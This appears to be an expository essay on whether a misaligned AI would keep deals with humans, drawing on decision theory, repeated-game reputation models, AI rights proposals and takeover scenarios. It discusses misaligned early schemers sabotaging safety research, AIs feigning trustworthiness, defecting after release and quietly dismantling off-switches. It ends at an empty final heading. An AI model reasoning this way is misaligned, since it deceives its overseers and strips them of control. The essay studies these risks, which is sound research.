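# Decision theory and reputation as reasons for advanced AI to keep deals with humans

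## Why a powerful AI might break a deal it has already profited from

Researchers in AI safety have begun to ask whether humans could strike deals with AI systems that do not share human goals. A deal here is an exchange of promises in which one side performs later than the other. Humans might offer money, computing power or a share of the future. In return, the AI might do honest work, own up to something or refrain from harm. The AI is usually misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not endorse. The subject is young, and Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, a 2026 article for general readers, describes a circle of only a few dozen people. They reason that an AI strong enough to try for power, but not sure of winning, might take a peaceful option if it had one.

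In some of these deals, the AI does its part last, when it has become too strong to punish. Suppose humans keep a very capable misaligned AI on a computer it cannot leave. The AI wants resources for a project of its own (the stock example is making as many paperclips as possible). It offers to give humanity half of all future resources once it has grown to full strength, if the humans let it out now. They agree. By the time the AI has to hand over the resources, nobody can stop it, so the question is whether it will keep its promise.

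Nate Soares discusses this case in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. In the example, humans agree to an AI takeover in exchange for a promise. Takeover means the AI gains so much power that humans can no longer stop or punish it, so they cannot enforce the promise when it comes due. If the AI then defects, meaning it breaks the deal after receiving its benefit, it remains free and ends up with twice as much as it would have by keeping its promise.

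### The prisoner's dilemma and the last move

The prisoner's dilemma is game theorists' standard model of this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later invented the story of two prisoners and their sentences to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists.

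*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies the game to humans and a misaligned AI of roughly human-level power. Each side can either attack, by trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

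If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. So attacking is better for the AI whatever the humans do, and because the table is symmetrical, attacking is also better for the humans whatever the AI does. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each have got 3,000 if both had ignored the other. Any payoffs in the same order would give the same result.

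A mutual promise not to attack changes nothing in the table unless something enforces it. Salib and Goldstein doubt that contract law could enforce a promise this large, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach.

The result rests on assumptions that Arbital, an online reference work, lists for the prisoners' version. Both players are strictly selfish, and neither cares about honour or reputation. Nobody can enforce anything, and each player values every year out of prison equally. The game is also one-shot, meaning that the players meet once and nothing later depends on what they did. Anyone who expects a powerful AI to keep its word has to show that at least one of these assumptions fails, or else that the usual way of choosing in such games is mistaken.

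The boxed AI faces a slightly different game, because the moves come in order. Let the total of future resources be 1. If the humans keep the box shut, the AI gets 0. If they open it and the AI keeps the deal, each side gets half. If they open it and the AI defects, the AI gets 1 and the humans get nothing. At the last move, the AI is choosing between a half and 1, so it takes 1. Humans who foresee this never open the box, and the AI gets 0 instead of a half because it can't make a believable promise.

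### Two theories of rational choice

Whether the AI is right to take the whole depends on what it is to choose well. The usual approach scores an act by its expected utility. One lists the possible states of the world, takes the value of doing the act in each, weights each value by how probable that state is if one does the act, and adds up:

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

The controversy is over how to read the word "if". Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely the state is given the news that one has done this act. EDT therefore picks the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about and takes the past as fixed. *Causal decision theories*, an entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, gives a method for doing this, which is to imagine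 the universe exactly as it will be at the moment of acting, change only the act, and run the laws of physics forward.

The two theories mostly agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates their disagreement with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who think alike, know it, and cannot communicate. Take the payoffs in the table and suppose that each twin is 90 percent likely to do whatever the other does. Under EDT, ignoring is worth 0.9 × 3,000 = 2,700 and attacking is worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 1,400, so EDT recommends ignoring. CDT recommends attacking, because one twin's choice doesn't affect the other's, and attacking is worth at least 1,000 more whatever the chance that the other twin ignores.

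Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick brought into philosophy in 1969, has the same structure and is closer to the boxed AI's situation. The chooser can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it foresaw that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, EDT values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. CDT recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is in the closed box and the open box adds a thousand dollars either way. People who take one box usually get the million, but defenders of CDT answer that the set-up rewards irrational people.

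A CDT agent in the released AI's position would defect. Its release has already happened, and nothing it does now can change that. Keeping the deal would mean giving up half of its resources without causing anything it values in return.

EDT also recommends against paying in the basic example. The AI already knows that the humans let it out, so the probability that they did is 1 whether or not it pays, and paying provides no further evidence of the release. EDT could recommend payment only if the choice were evidence about something still uncertain, such as what similar agents elsewhere are doing. Two newer proposals, functional and updateless decision theory, differ from both CDT and EDT at this step.

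A CDT agent can foresee this loss, and while still confined it would turn itself into a promise-keeper if doing so would cause the humans to release it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that CDT can approve of cultivating a disposition to take one box in Newcomb's problem, even though it rejects the act of taking one box. So CDT allows an agent to bind itself in advance. But if the AI is released and nothing binds it, it will decide afresh whether to keep its promise.

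The argument also assumes that the AI cares only about its own goals and can always use more resources. Lukas Finnveden, in *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, considers AIs that could satisfy their wants with less than a millionth of the universe's resources. Such an AI gains next to nothing by keeping the humans' half. Finnveden also thinks that AIs may inherit ethical precepts from people, including that it is wrong to deceive someone who genuinely offers to collaborate. Either possibility would greatly weaken the example. But nobody can count on getting an AI of either kind, and the hard case is an AI that wants everything and has no scruples.

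### Who performs first

In many useful deals, the AI delivers its side first, so it has no chance to profit and then defect. For example, a misaligned AI might show its developers that it can reason covertly, or point out a security hole it has been saving for later. The developers confirm that what it revealed is real, then give it what they promised. But the developers might not keep their promise, and an AI that expects this will stay quiet.

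Such an arrangement has been tried at least once, on a small scale. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Kyle Fish, who leads work on model welfare at the AI developer Anthropic, gave the model Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, with up to $4,000 going to causes of its choice. They wanted to know whether this would stop it from lying to them. Transformer reports that Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time and that the researchers donated the $4,000. The money made no more difference than offering to pass Claude's objections to Fish. The trial is therefore weak evidence that payment influences AI systems, though it does show that humans can carry out their side of a deal.

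Other deals depend on what the AI does afterwards. It might promise to stop sabotaging safety research, to put real effort into work that no human can grade, or not to attempt a takeover. A week of good behaviour is weak evidence about any of these. One remedy is to delay payment. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, an early proposal of this kind, suggests that humans pay after the period of explosive AI progress is over, when checking what the AIs did should be extremely easy. If developers keep good records and eventually gain tools for reading an old model's motives, they can find out years later whether it kept its promises.

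Checking late whether an AI kept its promise helps only if humans are still in charge by then. The boxed AI's promise of half of the universe is easy to verify, but if the AI breaks it, the humans will know they were cheated and be unable to do anything about it. An AI's reputation or its decision theory could matter in cases like this. Neither is needed when the AI completes its side of the deal before humans do theirs, or when humans can still punish it for breaking the deal.

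### Early schemers and their stake in a human future

Most proposals avoid this problem by choosing a weaker AI to deal with. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) makes the best-known version of this argument. An early schemer is a misaligned AI that conspires against its developers but has little chance of taking over by itself. The paper sets the threshold at roughly a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. In its example, an AI in March 2028 secretly undermines safety research but never finds an opportunity worth the risk. That December it is replaced by a more capable misaligned model, whose deployment eventually leads to takeover. The paper suggests that a deal with the first model might have prevented the second from being deployed.

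Under one proposal, developers donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money stays invested until society is stable and someone can judge whether the AI cooperated. In return, the AI reveals its misalignment, stops its sabotage and helps make later systems safe.

The early schemer has good reason to consider a deal because its alternatives are poor. It can expect a stronger model to replace it soon, so to keep any influence it needs a successor that takes over and cares about its goals. The successor may well want something else, and the two cannot agree terms in advance because the successor does not exist yet. The early schemer could try to shape its successor's values in training, but it would have to do this secretly, and its own developers have just failed at the same task while working openly.

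Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to their amount and gets nothing if its takeover fails. It should prefer a deal if the share on offer, multiplied by the probability it assigns to humans following through, exceeds its chance of winning everything. An AI with a 1 percent chance should accept 4 percent of the future even if it thinks humans are only 50 percent likely to follow through, since the offer is then worth 2 percent to it. Finnveden works through a more dangerous case, in which humans sincerely offer half of all future resources, there is perhaps a 50 percent chance that they follow through, and the AI applies a further 50 percent discount because it cannot fully trust what it sees. The offer is then worth 12.5 percent to the AI, enough to head off a takeover attempt with a 10 percent chance of success. Finnveden is hesitant about giving up so much to prevent so small a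 risk, which seems reasonable.

If an AI is nearly certain to win, an offer of half of everything is not enough, however much it trusts the humans. Redwood Research therefore expects powerful AIs that always want more to ignore the offer and try to take over. It says the argument also holds if "taking over" means getting only a substantial share of total power.

The early schemer, though, has a stake in keeping the deal. Its payment will come from a future in which humans are in control, so it would lose that payment by helping a later AI seize power. The authors offer this as grounds for optimism even where nobody can verify the AI's behaviour until much later. The incentive is an ordinary one that a CDT agent would respond to, but it lasts only while the AI expects more from its payment than from a power grab. The authors guess that a misaligned AI's prospects improve drastically once it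 can automate AI research completely. The scheme works in good part because the AI that signs the deal becomes obsolete before it becomes that powerful. The boxed AI has no such stake once it is out, because it could simply take anything humans have.

### Whether greater capability could help

On this account, deals get worse as AIs get stronger, but the opposite may be true. An imagined objector in Soares's essay argues that if an AI could get more paperclips by trading with humans, it should be smart enough to find some way to complete the trade. Soares answers that the same intelligence gives it an even stronger incentive to fake sincerity. That is a serious reply, but it doesn't resolve the objector's puzzle. An AI that would truly keep its side of the deal, and that humans could recognise as such, gets out of the box with half the universe, while one that nobody can trust stays in the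 box with nothing. A more capable AI might also look further ahead and care how others will judge its record. It might even have worked out a better theory of choice than CDT.

Foresight gives an AI reason to keep a deal only while something it wants still depends on how it treats humans after a takeover. Salib and Goldstein think that the ordinary reasons to cooperate last longer than many people expect but vanish for an arbitrarily powerful AI. If humans can no longer affect what the AI wants, some other observer would have to learn of the betrayal and be able to penalize it. For the AI to keep the deal because of its decision theory, the humans' choice to open the box must have depended somehow on what the AI would do years later, and they may not understand how it thinks well enough for that. It is also unclear whether real AI systems will reason in any of these ways, and whether those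 that do will apply that reasoning to deals with humans.

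## Continued dealings with humans as a reason to perform

People often keep promises to those they will need again. A shopkeeper who cheats a regular customer gains a little money but loses that customer's business. The same motive could lead an AI that cares nothing for humans to keep its deals with them, as long as it still has something to lose by breaking them. The AI wouldn't need an unusual decision theory for this, because an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) also counts the future trade it would lose by breaking a promise.

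### How much future trade a promise needs

Suppose an AI and a group of humans deal with each other once per period, and each period of cooperation is worth V to the AI. Breaking a promise now would bring the AI a one-time gain of G. The humans will keep dealing with it until it breaks a promise, and never again after that. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the AI gives to the next period compared with this one, so that a benefit n periods away counts for dⁿ.

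If the AI keeps its promise, it gets V in every later period, which is worth V × (d + d² + d³ + …) to it today. That sum comes to V × d/(1 − d). If it breaks its promise, it gets G now and no further trade. So keeping the promise is at least as good if

G ≤ V × d/(1 − d)

or, rearranged, if d is at least G/(G + V).

If G = 10 and V = 1, cheating once brings as much as ten periods of cooperation, and the AI keeps its promise if d is at least 10/11, or about 0.91. Future trade is worth 19 to the AI at d = 0.95, so it performs, but less than 6 at d = 0.85, so it doesn't.

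The weight d reflects both the AI's patience and the chance that there will be a next period. An AI that values the future as much as the present, but sees a 10 percent chance each period that the relationship will end, has a d of 0.9. In this example, that is slightly too low to make performing worthwhile.

An AI with very long-range goals might be extremely patient, and so give nearly full weight to V, the value of its future dealings with humans. But V may shrink as the AI stops needing humans, which would weaken its reason to perform however patient it is.

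| Value of cooperation per period (V) | Weight on the next period needed when G = 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 |
| 0.1 | 0.990 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 |
| 0 | no weight below 1 is enough |

When V is 0, future trade is worth nothing to the AI, however much it cares about the future. If humans use up more than they supply, V is negative, and a patient AI has even more reason to get rid of them.

V measures what the AI would lose by breaking its promise, which can be much less than the value of what humans have to offer. For example, humans may own power stations that the AI badly wants, but if it can take them, it loses nothing when humans refuse to sell.

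### When both sides know which round is the last

The calculation above assumes that the dealings have no fixed end. Suppose two players will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times and both know it. In the tenth round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both cheat. In the ninth, both know they will cheat in the tenth whatever they do now, so cooperating earns no reward and they cheat again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) point out in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that it works for any finite number of rounds. They call the result disturbing because people in experiments commonly cooperate for a while and earn more than the theory predicts.

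A takeover could serve as the last round. If everyone knew that an AI would be beyond human control by a certain date, humans would expect it to cheat on that date however it had behaved before. Behaving well the day before would not earn it their trust, so it would have no reputational reason to behave well then either, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier day.

The obvious way out is to make the ending uncertain. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions tournaments that run for a random number of rounds. Nobody can then pick out the last round and reason back from it, and the chance of another round becomes part of d. Even a little uncertainty may be enough. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a paper on games of unknown length, proves that cooperation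 becomes possible after a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds. (Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.)

Nobody can predict the date of an AI takeover, so this result gives some hope that an AI would keep deals that fall due before one. It gives little reason to expect the boxed AI to keep its promise, which falls due after the takeover. By then the AI can see that the game has ended, and it will probably have known this before the humans did.

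### A small doubt about what kind of player one faces

Kreps and colleagues found another way to get cooperation, which works even when both players know which round is last. In their model, one player believes that the other is probably an ordinary opportunist but has a small probability, q, of being able to play only tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

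The AI can be treated as the player under suspicion. In each round, each side gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets a (more than 1) and the other side gets b (less than 0).

An opportunistic AI that cheats while the humans are cooperating gives itself away, because a tit-for-tat player would never do that. It becomes common knowledge that the AI is an opportunist, backward induction takes over, and both sides cheat until the end. The AI has gained a once and gets nothing more. If it imitates tit-for-tat instead, it keeps the humans' doubt alive. The humans have reason to go on cooperating because, if the AI really is a tit-for-tat player, they can earn 1 in every remaining round, whereas an opportunist can exploit them only once before they stop. Kreps and colleagues prove that the opportunist will imitate tit-for-tat for as long as the number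 of rounds left is greater than

(2a − 4b + 2q)/q

The payoffs in the earlier table of attacking and ignoring, rescaled to fit this model, give a = 2 and b = −0.5. If the humans think there is a 1 percent chance that the AI is a tit-for-tat player, the formula gives 602 rounds. With a 10 percent chance, it gives 62. These numbers do not depend on the length of the game, so in a game of 10,000 rounds with a 1 percent chance, the opportunist cooperates for at least the first 9,398. According to the paper, these bounds are loose, so cooperation may last longer.

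Cooperation can continue even when the humans know that the AI is an opportunist, provided the AI isn't sure that they know. The AI keeps pretending in the hope of deceiving them, and the humans pretend to be deceived because they benefit too. The basic model has some experimental support. Andreoni and Miller tested it directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well.

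However, the AI protects its reputation only for the sake of future rounds. Once it can win outright, it loses nothing if the humans learn that it isn't a tit-for-tat player, whether they had thought the chance that it was one was 1 percent or 90 percent.

The model also implies that humans can't learn which type of AI they face by watching it while many rounds remain, because the opportunist and the tit-for-tat player behave identically during that time. If the humans began with a 1 percent chance that the AI was a tit-for-tat player, their estimate should still be 1 percent after thousands of kept promises. A long record shows that the AI has had reasons to cooperate so far, but it is poor evidence about whether the AI will keep a promise that falls due after those reasons have gone.

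### Treaties with people who could no longer resist

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* uses colonial history to argue that last rounds do occur in real life. Some Native Americans made treaties with European colonists, who broke a number of them when they wanted the land after all and the tribes could no longer resist. The colonists had other partners to consider, but other governments already did not fully trust them, so one more betrayal did them little harm. The supplement also cites Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's forces in the eighteenth century. The British East India Company offered to help him become Bengal's ruler, and soon afterwards the company ruled Bengal in all but name.

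On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that history is mixed. Some European factions mostly kept their treaties, and some of the tribes involved still exist. Many rulers generously rewarded supporters, even foreign ones, who had helped them to power. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this good faith to a quirk of human evolution. They argue that an instinct to keep promises only when one's reputation was at stake would have been hard to evolve, so people evolved a general dislike of cheating instead. They doubt that training would happen to give an AI the same dislike.

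If they are right, the grateful rulers are weak evidence about how an AI would behave. But the broken treaties are also weaker evidence than they first appear. The supplement itself suggests that the colonists may have felt no guilt about betraying people of another race, and an AI might not share that prejudice. No one in this argument counts how often the strong kept or broke their word, either. The examples show that a party can treat a treaty as no longer binding once the other side is helpless, but not how likely an AI would be to do so.

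### Whether an AI would go on needing humans

These arguments assume that takeover is a point after which humans have nothing to sell and no way to retaliate. The best reply, from Salib and Goldstein, is that this point may be far off. They want the law to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Courts could then enforce ordinary exchanges, such as computing power for a vaccine, and millions of these might make peace worth more than war.

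In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 and ends all trade. After 1,667 exchanges, a peaceful AI has earned more than an attacker. They leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. But if d is 0.999, an endless series of exchanges is worth only 3,000 today, so no number of them will match the attack. The condition from earlier in this section requires a d of at least 0.9994. How demanding this is depends on how often the two sides trade. An AI that trades every day could meet it while valuing a gain a year away at about 80 percent of the same gain today, but one that trades once a year would need to be almost perfectly patient.

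Even then, peace depends on some trust. In the finished model, both sides do best by trading, but each should attack if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak and humans could exploit them instead. Giving up that advantage would be a believable sign that humans meant to trade.

Humans and AIs must also have something to trade. Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to become better than humans at every task that AIs value, but they argue that trade could continue because of comparative advantage. For example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that wants to discover prime numbers might hire people to look after its servers so that it can use all its computing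 power to find primes.

This argument works only if the AI is short of something that humans hardly use, such as computer chips, which people can live without. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. The argument also compares trading only with doing everything oneself, but a powerful AI could also take what it wants. Human labour gives the AI a reason to keep a promise only if it would get less of that labour by force than by paying.

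Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade discourages violence among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but neither comes from a case in which one side could do entirely without the other.

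### If power shifts gradually

A slow shift in power would help because it divides one big temptation into small ones. In the example with G = 10 and V = 1, the AI needed a d of at least 10/11. If it gained its freedom in ten steps and could gain only 1 by cheating at each, a d of 1/2 would be enough, because humans could respond by refusing the next step.

This works only if every step is small and humans can stop after each one. Salib and Goldstein would use the law to maintain both conditions. In return for their rights, AIs would have a duty not to improve their own abilities without human oversight, and not to build up weapons or political influence.

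Research on war suggests that much depends on how fast power shifts. Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war because they undermine bargains. One case he analyses is bargaining over something that will change who has power later. Letting an AI out of its box is a bargain of this kind. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), is less hopeful about the pace of AI progress than his paper with Salib might suggest. He expects sudden jumps in ability as developers add data and computing power, and perhaps exponential growth if AIs improve themselves. He therefore proposes a cap on increases in AI capabilities.

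Even if AI takes complete control gradually, there is still a last step. Humans would do better to collect what they are owed along the way, and to ask for things the AI could not take back. A cure for a disease remains useful after relations break down, but an AI that has taken complete control can reclaim any territory it handed over.

### If the AI is unsure that it has won

An AI might also keep its word because it could lose a fight, or win one only after heavy losses. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Fighting then gives each side an expected 40 percent of the original total, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more.

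The same arithmetic shows how unsure of winning an AI must be to have reason to keep a promise. Suppose it owes humans half of everything, and a fight would again destroy a fifth. Keeping the deal leaves the AI with 50 percent, while fighting is worth 80 percent multiplied by its chance of winning. It should keep the deal only if it puts that chance below 62.5 percent, and an AI that has almost taken over will put it higher. But if it owes humans only 1 percent, it should keep the deal whenever it sees more than a 1 percent chance of losing, even if the fight would destroy nothing. So an AI could still have reason to keep a modest promise long after it had lost its reason to keep a promise of half the universe.

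For the AI to have such doubts, humans must keep some power to hurt it. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off-switch that works only some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if humans were about to lose. Either could make an attack too damaging to the AI to be worthwhile, without giving humans much chance of winning. A patient AI, though, could keep its promises only until it had quietly dismantled these threats. After that, it would have reason to honor its deals only if someone other than its human partners might hold the betrayal against it.

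## Reputation with later AI generations and other observers

An AI with nothing left to fear from humans may still care how others judge it. Other AIs may exist alongside it, more capable ones may follow, and it may one day meet alien civilisations. If any of them would treat it worse for having cheated humans, it has a reason to keep its word, even if it follows causal decision theory (CDT).

### Cooperation that outlasts every member

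Economists use overlapping-generations models to study groups that last forever even though every member eventually leaves. Suppose each generation of AIs is in charge for one period and obsolete in the next. While in charge, a generation can gain 1 by taking its predecessors' property. Once obsolete, it has its own property, worth 3, which its successors can take. Everyone follows the rule of leaving obsolete AIs' property alone unless those AIs broke the rule themselves.

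A generation that obeys gives up 1 now to keep 3 later. If d is again the weight on the next period, obeying is worthwhile as long as d is at least 1/3. Generations can be short-lived, but each must expect another to come after it. If the AIs knew which generation would be the last, backward induction would undo the cooperation, as it does in a prisoner's dilemma of known length.

*Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) models how people with finite careers cooperate in an organisation that never ends. They cooperate more than a static model would predict. It can even be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks, because they have the most to lose if their colleagues stop cooperating with them, while someone about to retire has almost nothing to lose. An AI that expects to stay in charge for ever is like the worker about to retire, because it too has almost nothing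 to lose if others stop cooperating with it.

Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved the much more general result that players with finite lives can sustain approximately any mutually beneficial outcome if they live long enough and overlap for long enough.

The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but the same games also have an equilibrium in which nobody cooperates. In *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, 1998), people played a simple game of this kind, and those in the basic version failed to take advantage of its structure. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared two-member groups that replaced one member at a time with groups that replaced both at once. Newcomers to the overlapping groups paid attention to what had happened before they arrived, but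 not enough to raise cooperation substantially. AIs may reason better than laboratory volunteers, but to cooperate they would still have to expect one another to follow the rule.

Later AIs would also need to know enough about the past. An AI that sees its predecessor take someone's property can't tell whether the predecessor was stealing or punishing a thief unless it knows what happened before that. *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* examines payments from each generation to the one before it when people know the past imperfectly. Even mild gaps in their knowledge rule out these payments if everyone plays a fixed strategy. Randomised strategies can restore the payments, but not once each person's preferences vary slightly at random. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, likewise found that cooperation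 fails in certain classes of games if newcomers can see only recent history.

AIs could keep far better records than human societies do, so these results may matter less for them. But an AI that robs humans after a takeover may be the only one keeping records of the robbery.

### The precedent argument

Guive Assadi applies similar reasoning to AI in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. Assadi proposes that AIs with persistent goals should have the right to earn wages and own property, which would give them something to lose if property stopped being secure. If a group of AIs took everything from humans, each member would have to wonder whether its own property might be taken next.

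Assadi compares humans to Alaskans. Alaska has roughly $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war. According to Assadi, the main reason they don't is that everyone else would stop trusting that their own property was safe. People would then work and invest less, leaving less for anyone to buy. Assadi's historical example is Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi says this caused industrial output to fall by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also fighting a civil war then, so the figures overstate the effect of confiscation alone.

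In this argument, the AIs' interest in a general rule against taking what belongs to others protects people, even if they do no useful work and live off their investments. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights, it doesn't require AIs to want anything from humans.

Assadi had imagined three kinds of AI, from weak to very capable. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, objected that AIs could draw an obvious line between those who do useful work and those who don't. He said that even the weakest AIs might earn a wage when humans no longer could, so they would have no clear reason to feel threatened when the others robbed humans. Assadi replied that the weakest AIs will one day be useless too and will still own what they have saved, so they wouldn't want to set a precedent for robbing the useless.

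Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) also favours legal freedoms for AIs, chiefly so that unaligned AIs can pursue their goals openly instead of deceiving people. Arguments of this kind often compare AIs to people who expect to grow old. A society could take all the wealth of people over 90, who couldn't stop it, but most of its members hope to live past 90 themselves.

A single thief hardly affects what everyone else does, so an AI might reason that the rule against stealing will survive or collapse whatever it does, and steal while it can. But ordinary policing could deal with lone thieves. To take everything humans own, many AIs would probably have to act together, which would set a precedent.

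A harder case is an AI that never expects to become obsolete. Filan imagines a group of the best possible AIs doing 60 percent of all work while weaker AIs do the rest. Assadi thinks the best AIs might still choose not to rob humans, because doing so would frighten the weaker AIs, who would demand higher wages or stop working. But the strong AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers first. Neither speaker claims to know how that conflict would end.

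### How much fear of the future a promise needs

The arithmetic is much the same as for an AI that is unsure of winning a fight with humans. Suppose an AI controls everything and owes humans a share s, and that betraying them would raise by p the chance that later AIs take all it has. It should pay if

p ≥ s

So a betrayal has to raise that risk by 50 percentage points to protect a promise of half the universe, but by only one point to protect a promise of 1 percent. (This assumes that the AI values resources in proportion to their amount and would otherwise be safe. If later AIs were likely to rob it anyway, it would have less to protect.)

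p is large only if four things are likely: later AIs find out what happened, they have the power to reward or punish the first AI, the first AI does not control them, and they see its betrayal of humans as a sign of how it would treat them. If each has a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it, p is about 6 percent. That would protect a promise of 5 percent but do little for a promise of half. To protect half, each would need to be about 84 percent likely.

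Keeping AIs independent of one another may be hard. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that one AI might use a breakthrough to dominate all its competitors. Several AIs might also merge or build a single successor to represent their combined goals. Assadi accepts that the precedent argument fails if only one AI matters, but gives a runaway burst of AI software progress only a 5 to 10 percent chance.

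That estimate isn't quite conclusive, because an AI can escape the judgement of later AIs without outpacing every rival. If it designs its own successors, it can try to make them protect its property whatever it did to humans. To succeed, it would have to solve the alignment problem for AIs more capable than itself. If it couldn't, it would face powerful newcomers whose goals it couldn't predict, much as humans do now, and would have good reason to want a rule that protects weaker parties.

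### Whether cheating humans would mark an AI as a thief

Even if later AIs are independent and well informed, they may not care whether an earlier AI kept its deals with humans. *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?* argues that other AIs may not see an AI that robs humans as a thief, just as people don't see a farmer who takes a hen's eggs as one. Two AIs can agree to respect each other's property without agreeing that humans own anything, and both gain if they agree that humans own nothing.

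Assadi doubts that animals are the right comparison. People can't communicate with ants, so they don't trade with them. If ants could understand an offer of wages, people might hire them to clean the insides of pipes. Humans can understand contracts and property, even if they can't follow the more complex arrangements AIs may make among themselves. Amazon doesn't take a beach vendor's ice cream just because he doesn't understand how the company organises its business.

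But Amazon and the ice cream seller operate under a government that would punish the theft. After a takeover, AIs would be the government. The example shows how unequal parties can live together under the law, but it doesn't explain why the strongest party would keep the law in force.

On AXRP, Filan raises the more awkward example of pigs, which people kill even though pigs have some understanding of not wanting to be killed. If the precedent argument worked on people, those who expected more capable AIs to arrive might stop eating pigs to set a good example. Filan's impression is that people who work on AI risk are more often vegetarian than the general population, but that most of them still aren't. Assadi replies that pigs don't respect anyone's rights in return, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might one day treat them, whereas AIs will have known from the start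 that other AIs would follow.

Both replies have some force. Still, people who work on AI risk have thought about their AI successors more than almost anyone, and most of them haven't changed what they eat as a result. They may well believe that their diet will have no effect on what AIs do later. An AI could likewise conclude that its treatment of humans will have no effect on what later AIs do.

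History offers some evidence that breaking agreements damages a party's reputation, though perhaps only with certain observers. Assadi argues that when the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and removed them from their land, other tribes found its offers harder to take seriously, and the wars that followed became more costly. Those tribes were in much the same position as the Cherokees. If AIs follow this pattern, those most likely to be alarmed by a betrayal of humans would be weak ones, which are also the least able to punish it. Assadi also describes a case in which total expropriation probably did benefit the side that carried it out. British settlers in nineteenth-century Tasmania destroyed a society that had far less advanced technology, no authorities to negotiate with, and no legal system in common with the settlers. Assadi hopes that AIs will develop inside human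 institutions instead of meeting them suddenly from outside.

Economists have asked much the same question about why governments repay foreign lenders when no court can easily make them. One answer is that a government that defaults won't be able to borrow again in bad years. Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff showed in *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?* (1989) that this threat isn't enough if the government can still invest abroad, because it can save the money it would have repaid and draw on it in bad years instead of borrowing. Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe responded in *Models of Sovereign Debt* (1998) that a default may also make others trust the government less in its other relationships. If those relationships bring lasting benefits, the fear of losing them can support a large amount of borrowing.

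An AI after a takeover resembles the defaulting government in Bulow and Rogoff's model. It can invest whatever it owed to humans, and it will never need credit from them again. Cole and Kehoe's mechanism could still lead it to keep its deal, but only if its other partners concluded from a betrayal that it couldn't be trusted in general. Foreign investors have to judge a government's character largely by its conduct, whereas AIs might have more direct ways to tell whether another AI can be trusted.

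### Selective honesty

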